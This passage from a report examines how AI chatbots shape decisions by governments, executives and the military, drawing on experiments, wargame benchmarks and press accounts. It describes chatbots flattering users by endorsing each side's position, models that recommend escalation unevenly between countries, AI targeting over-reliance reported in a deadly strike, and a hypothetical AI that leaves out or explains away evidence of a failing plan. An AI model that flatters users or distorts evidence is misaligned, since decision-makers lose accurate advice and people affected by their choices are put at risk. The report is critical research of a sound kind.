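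Researchers could test whether using a chatbot makes people think more alike by randomly giving some people access to one for several months, then having everyone work on a new problem without it. If the chatbot users' reasons and methods were more alike than the other group's, the chatbot would have changed how they think as well as how they write.

### The same wrong answer for many voters

Voting rules are a simpler case, because a stated registration deadline is either right or wrong. But an error rate does not show whether many people received the same error. Suppose 1,000 voters in each of seven states ask a chatbot for their registration deadline, and one answer in seven is wrong. The chatbot might give the wrong date to about 143 people in every state, or to all 1,000 people in a single state. The second pattern is more likely to change an election result, and neighbours who asked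 the same chatbot could not correct each other. Outdated answers probably follow this pattern, because a chatbot that has learned last year's deadline is likely to repeat it to everyone who asks.

Asking a second chatbot would catch only mistakes the two do not share, so checking the election office's website would be safer. Some questions, such as which party to vote for, have no official answer. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), popular chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties when people ask them for voting advice.

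### How pandering and sameness coexist

Pandering and sameness can occur in one conversation because they affect different parts of the answer.

| Part of the answer | Pattern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user's argument | Varies with the user's politics | Bisbee and colleagues |
| Recommended news outlets and books | Vary with the user's politics | Bisbee and colleagues |
| Facts that remain politically sensitive | The same fact, stated more or less firmly | Bisbee and colleagues |
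| Facts with a strong expert consensus | Much the same for everyone | Bisbee and colleagues, Burn-Murdoch |
| Ideas and phrasing, when users reveal nothing about themselves | Similar, especially within one model | Jiang and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues |

If a chatbot tailors its answers to each user's occupation and politics, the answers will vary more across the population, as Yao's results suggest, but each person may hear fewer views that differ from their own. Giving everyone the same answer has the reverse effect. A chatbot can avoid this trade-off by presenting several viewpoints to each user, provided that it does not choose them to suit the user.

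Suppose the finance minister favours gas rationing, the energy minister opposes it, and both consult the same chatbot. It tells each minister that their position is reasonable and supplies arguments for it. It also gives both the same outdated figure for the gas in storage, and doesn't tell either of them that the country could buy gas elsewhere. At the cabinet meeting the ministers disagree more sharply than before, so their colleagues assume they have thought independently. Nobody questions the storage figure, because the only two people who looked it up agree on it. The prime minister could catch the mistake by asking both ministers where the figure came from.

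## Executives, officials and security experts

Most experiments on AI advice recruit members of the public, who have a few minutes, no staff and little at stake. A minister usually knows more about the subject, has civil servants who can check a chatbot's answers, and can do far more harm by acting on a wrong one. Experiments with professionals suggest expertise protects people from some bad advice, particularly when they can check it themselves. But few of these experiments test decisions like those a cabinet makes.

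### Executives and a share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), participants saw a chart of the recent price and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and everyone forecast again.

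| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | +$5.11 | −$2.20 |
| Accuracy, compared with first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts that included decimals | More | Fewer |

Parra-Moyano and colleagues treated decimals in a price forecast as a sign of overconfidence, since $142.37 looks more certain than $140. But an executive who copied a figure from ChatGPT would have copied its decimals too. Asking executives for a range that they expected to contain the price nine times out of ten would have measured their confidence more directly.

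A bigger weakness of the accuracy finding is that everyone's error depended on the same price on the same day. Suppose two executives both start with a forecast of $150, and each changes it by their group's average amount. The table shows how far off they would be if the price ended at $140 or $160.

| Price a month later | First forecast | After ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|---|
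| $140 | $10.00 | $15.11 | $7.80 |
| $160 | $10.00 | $4.89 | $12.20 |

The stock's actual price evidently ended below most of the forecasts. If it had ended well above them, the same conversations with ChatGPT would have made executives more accurate, and the same discussions with peers would have made them less accurate. The experiment is fairly good evidence that this version of ChatGPT made executives more optimistic about a rising stock, but very weak evidence that chatbots make executives' forecasts worse in general. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which included stock-market forecasting among its tasks, an ordinary chatbot reduced errors on questions with correct answers.

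The comparison with peers also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because only the group without ChatGPT talked to colleagues, which may have helped. The ChatGPT group's second forecasts were worse than its first, but nobody reconsidered a forecast alone, so we can't tell how the forecasts would have changed without advice.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT extrapolated from the past trend, that its detailed answers impressed executives, and that those who talked to peers were afraid of looking naive. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. The model also had no live market data, which many current chatbots can look up. The researchers recommend consulting an AI first and then debating its answer with colleagues, although no group in the experiment did both. A stronger test would compare executives who consulted an AI, peers, both or neither,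 and have each forecast dozens of prices over many months.

An older experiment suggests that professionals can also misjudge which tasks an AI is good at. Fortune (2023) describes a study of more than 750 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Those who used GPT-4 performed 40 per cent better than a control group at inventing and marketing a product, but 23 per cent worse at solving a fictitious company's problems using performance data and an interview transcript. Current models might do well on both tasks, but users would still need to recognise which tasks the models do badly.

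### Military officers and AI advice

Researchers who study military AI distinguish automation bias, which is following a machine too readily, from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting its advice too readily. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who were 25 or under, had attended university and had done the same experiment in 2022.

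Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age, trust in AI and accuracy in practice rounds, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

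Cadets also paid more attention to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was an AI or a human. A minister could do as the cadets did by asking how often a system has been right on similar questions before deciding how much weight to give its advice.

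Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. These figures probably exaggerate the aversion, because they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who was right at first and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The percentages for cadets are based on 516 trials, which is close to the expected total with any AI advice: 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and advice in about four rounds out of nine, would give roughly 520.

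The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because of their West Point training or because of the kind of people who attend West Point. Compared with the public, they were also better at the task in practice, knew more about AI, and took part three years later. The result doesn't necessarily apply to older officers or to ministers. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) found that people who know a little about AI can trust it too much. This may be more true of a minister who has used a chatbot for a few months than of a trained cadet.

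Serving military personnel may be more wary of AI when lives are at risk. In a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system (abstract reproduced in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was especially large when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

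This is useful evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. But a difference in approval rates does not show which decisions were right. If an AI recommends the wrong target, distrust saves lives, and an explanation that removes it could get people killed. Participants also knew that nobody would die and that no commander was waiting for an answer.

In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. They were supposed to shoot only if the stranger showed hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.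 The trainees apparently relied on what they could see for themselves, such as whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

A minister in the cabinet room cannot inspect a gas storage site, and so has more reason than these officers to rely on an adviser. Staff could give the minister some of the officers' advantage by providing the original meter readings along with the chatbot's estimate.

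Ignoring AI can also do harm. In a US Air Force experiment that Breaking Defense (2026) describes, the best of several AI tools produced battle plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. Kahn and colleagues give an older example of misplaced distrust. In 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

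### How politicians respond to evidence

Unlike cadets, politicians have usually taken a public position before they see the evidence. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians information to interpret in survey experiments. The politicians' existing attitudes biased their reading of it. Additional evidence increased this bias, although the researchers had expected it to reduce the bias.

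Hjort and colleagues report in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) that Brazilian mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and revised their beliefs when they received them. In another experiment, telling mayors about research on reminder letters for taxpayers made their municipalities ten percentage points more likely to send such letters.

The subject of the evidence may explain much of the difference. Few politicians have an ideological stake in reminder letters, so they have little reason to resist evidence about them. Similarly, a minister may accept a chatbot's estimate of gas reserves but reject equally good evidence that a policy they championed caused a gas shortage.

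Neither study involved AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded the public mainly by making many specific claims. If politicians defend their positions harder as evidence accumulates, as the Danish result suggests, this method could fail with them. Researchers could test this by giving politicians one, five or twenty accurate arguments against a policy they support, from either a chatbot or a civil servant.

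### Crisis simulations

Governments rehearse emergencies with war games, in which players decide how to respond to a fictional crisis. Researchers have used these games to compare AI systems with people. The comparisons test what AI recommends, not what officials do with its recommendations.

The best-known comparison of human experts and AI models used models that are now old. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 people with backgrounds in government, intelligence, the military or academic research played a wargame in 48 teams. Each team advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In separate games, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams of such experts.

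The 21 possible actions ranged from holding fire to military strikes. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on ten, and GPT-4o on nine. The differences on these actions were not statistically significant, but 48 human teams are too few to rule out moderate ones. All three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets.

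The simulated discussions were much less realistic than the choices. The simulated players made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to each other, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. A government that used these models to simulate a rival cabinet's reaction would therefore have received much the same answer regardless of who was in that cabinet.

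In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on four simulated crises that groups of MBA students had already played. The crises concerned the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. For each country or organisation, players picked one economic, one security and one political action from a list. The table shows how often each model picked the same action as the students.

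| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each list had three to six actions, so picking at random would match the students' choices between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models did no better than chance. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people revise their strategies differently as a crisis develops.

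The experiment's design offers simpler explanations. The students discussed the first round's results before making their second choices, but the published prompt had each model make both rounds' choices at once, so the models seem to have chosen without knowing those results. The wildfire, on which models and students agreed most, also had only one round, so its absence lowered the average agreement in the second.

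Agreement with students would not make a model's advice good. Comparing the models' explanations with their actions is more useful. About a third of the explanations relied mainly on stability and de-escalation, yet every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students escalated too, and escalation may have been sensible. But a minister should judge such advice by the action it recommends, because a model can recommend a severe action in calm language.

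### Advice that changes with the model and the instructions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, asked seven models to choose between responses to 400 invented situations. The researchers produced 66,473 questions by changing which countries appeared in each situation. In one situation, a country declares a border treaty void, calling it unequal, but its neighbour insists that the border stands. The disputed area contains important natural resources. The first country can accept the existing border or send in troops to force a negotiation.

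Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. An American diplomat who asked one of these models what China should do could therefore have received a more peaceful answer than if they had asked what the United States should do in the same situation.

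Jensen and colleagues say that such questions have no objectively correct answer. A high rate of escalation is not necessarily a mistake, since a country that never threatens force may invite an attack. The variation is a problem mainly for a government that does not know about it. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* that the Claude, GPT and Mistral models and the larger Llama model chose to reduce the intensity of conflicts. The claim in fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* that the benchmark found AI to be "hawkish to a fault" is therefore too sweeping.

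A few words of instruction can change a model's advice as much as switching to another model. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had a small Mistral model play eight countries for 14 simulated days. They scored each action from −2 (for steps such as starting peace talks) to 60 (for a nuclear attack). They then tried several simple changes, including lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

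| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for private thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it used one model, one starting situation and ten runs of each version. It also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that surrendered everything without a fight would have scored very well.

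Human experts have also graded chatbots' advice on real conflicts. For *AI on the Frontline*, Freeman and Bussemaker (2025) asked six chatbots three questions, about Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two five-person teams from the Institute for Integrated Transitions, a conflict-resolution organisation, scored the answers on ten criteria, such as whether the chatbot disclosed risks and did basic due diligence. The average score was 27 out of 100, with Gemini highest at 37.8 and DeepSeek lowest at 20.7.

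These low scores mean that the answers did not follow the procedure the institute considers professional. No human mediator answered the same questions, so the scores do not measure how much worse the chatbots were than people. Some of the faults may be easy to correct. Telling the chatbots to ask about the user's situation and explain the risks before recommending anything might raise the scores considerably.

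A single good memo is even weaker evidence. The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes a test by Alex de Waal, a researcher on conflict and famine. After the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran, he asked Claude to write the memo that a national security adviser might have written before the attack, using only sources from before it. In about four minutes, Claude wrote a memo that warned Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz and gave a rapid Iranian collapse only a 10 to 15 per cent chance.

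De Waal checked that all the sources predated the attack. But he already knew what had happened when he chose the question, and he asked for risks. A fairer test would record forecasts before a decision, including for attacks that never happen. De Waal also does not know what Trump's advisers told him or whether he listened, so a lack of good advice may not have been the problem.

### What governments do with AI

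American officials already have several government chatbots. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* lists the State Department's StateChat, the Defense Department's NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, and ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI's version for government agencies. We can infer little about deliberation from the existence of these tools, because an official may use them to summarise a document, draft a letter or decide what to recommend.

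Military targeting is the most widely reported use of AI in war, and its effects are disputed. American forces fighting Iran in 2026 used Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, according to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

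Even if over-reliance on AI contributed to that strike, the case is weak evidence about whether AI advisers improve deliberation, because it concerns how a military organisation found and approved targets rather than how leaders weighed the arguments for going to war. Outdated intelligence could also have misled people working without AI.

Speed may still matter for deliberation. If one team had to review 1,000 targets in a day, it would have less than a minute and a half for each. Many teams probably shared the work, and Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of Israeli operators having only seconds to approve each target were probably wrong. Shereshevsky raises a different concern, which applies even if every target is lawful and carefully reviewed. Traditional methods might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system might identify 50 in a day. Armed forces do not have to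 attack every lawful target. Limited capacity has often been one reason for their restraint, so with AI, leaders would have to choose restraint deliberately.

Faster systems can also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. Before 2026, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting unit of more than 2,000. Most of those 2,000 probably had no say in individual strikes, but some may have known something missing from the data, as the energy minister does after talking to a pipeline engineer.

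### Staff, secrecy and control of the adviser

Leaders differ from participants in experiments partly because other people filter the information that reaches them. Staff can correct a chatbot's mistakes, but they may also hide bad news from a leader who controls their careers. An AI adviser could help because it has no job to lose. A minister surrounded by loyal supporters might hear the best argument against rationing from a chatbot before any of them raised it.

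That benefit disappears if the chatbot flatters the minister as well. The two kinds of flattery could reinforce each other, because staff who learn what the chatbot told the minister may write their advice to match. The minister would then mistake their memos for independent confirmation, when all of them derive from one conversation. Asking staff for their views before showing them the chatbot's answer would prevent this.

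Governments may also lose the people best able to check the advice. The fp21 commentary argues that career diplomats can spot an AI's errors because they can do the work themselves, but that a department under pressure to save money may consider their knowledge the easiest to replace. Political appointees have more protection because they hold the authority to decide. This argument is based on one commentator's experience of American diplomacy, not on measurements. A government could test it by planting known errors in practice memos and comparing how many its staff catch before and after a round of cuts.

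Secrecy makes the other problems with AI advisors harder to detect. Outside researchers can audit a public chatbot with thousands of questions, but not a classified one with private instructions. If a secret operation fails, few people learn what the AI recommended, and its developers may never find out that the advice was wrong. Secrecy can also worsen the advice officials get from public chatbots. Because officials cannot enter classified facts, the chatbot may confidently answer a different question from the one the cabinet faces.

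Time pressure makes it more tempting to skip these checks. A memo produced in four minutes can reach a leader before any expert has finished reading the intelligence. That is valuable if the leader would otherwise have no analysis. But people tend to follow an estimate more closely when they see it before forming their own, and the first memo to arrive may also determine which options later memos cover.

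The greatest difference may be that a leader can choose or change the adviser. Elbaum and Panter made a model less aggressive with fewer than 50 extra words, and a leader who wanted a war could presumably make one more aggressive just as easily. CSIS recommends that national security agencies tailor models to their strategic needs. Tailoring can correct faults such as ignorance of a country's alliances, but it can also build the leader's assumptions into every answer. Colleagues notice when a leader replaces a sceptical general and may ask why, but they may not notice a new sentence in a chatbot's instructions.

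A leader can also get the advice they want without changing any instructions, by asking several models and showing the cabinet only the answer they prefer. Suppose seven models each have a 30 per cent chance of recommending force on some question, independently of each other. A leader who asks all seven will receive at least one such recommendation 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁷). Real models' answers are correlated, which lowers this figure, but the leader can raise it by rewording the question and asking again.

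A cabinet can prevent this by agreeing on the models and their instructions before a crisis, having an office outside the leader's control maintain them, and giving every member the full record of questions and answers, even if the record is kept secret from the public.

Researchers could run a war game with serving officials to test whether leaders who control an AI adviser are slower to abandon a failing plan. Some teams would have no AI, some would have an AI with fixed instructions, and some would have an AI whose instructions the team's leader could rewrite in private. Halfway through, every team would receive strong evidence that its plan was failing. If the teams whose leaders controlled the AI were slower to change course, researchers could check the transcripts to see whether the AI had left out the evidence, explained it away, or presented it fairly to a leader who ignored it.
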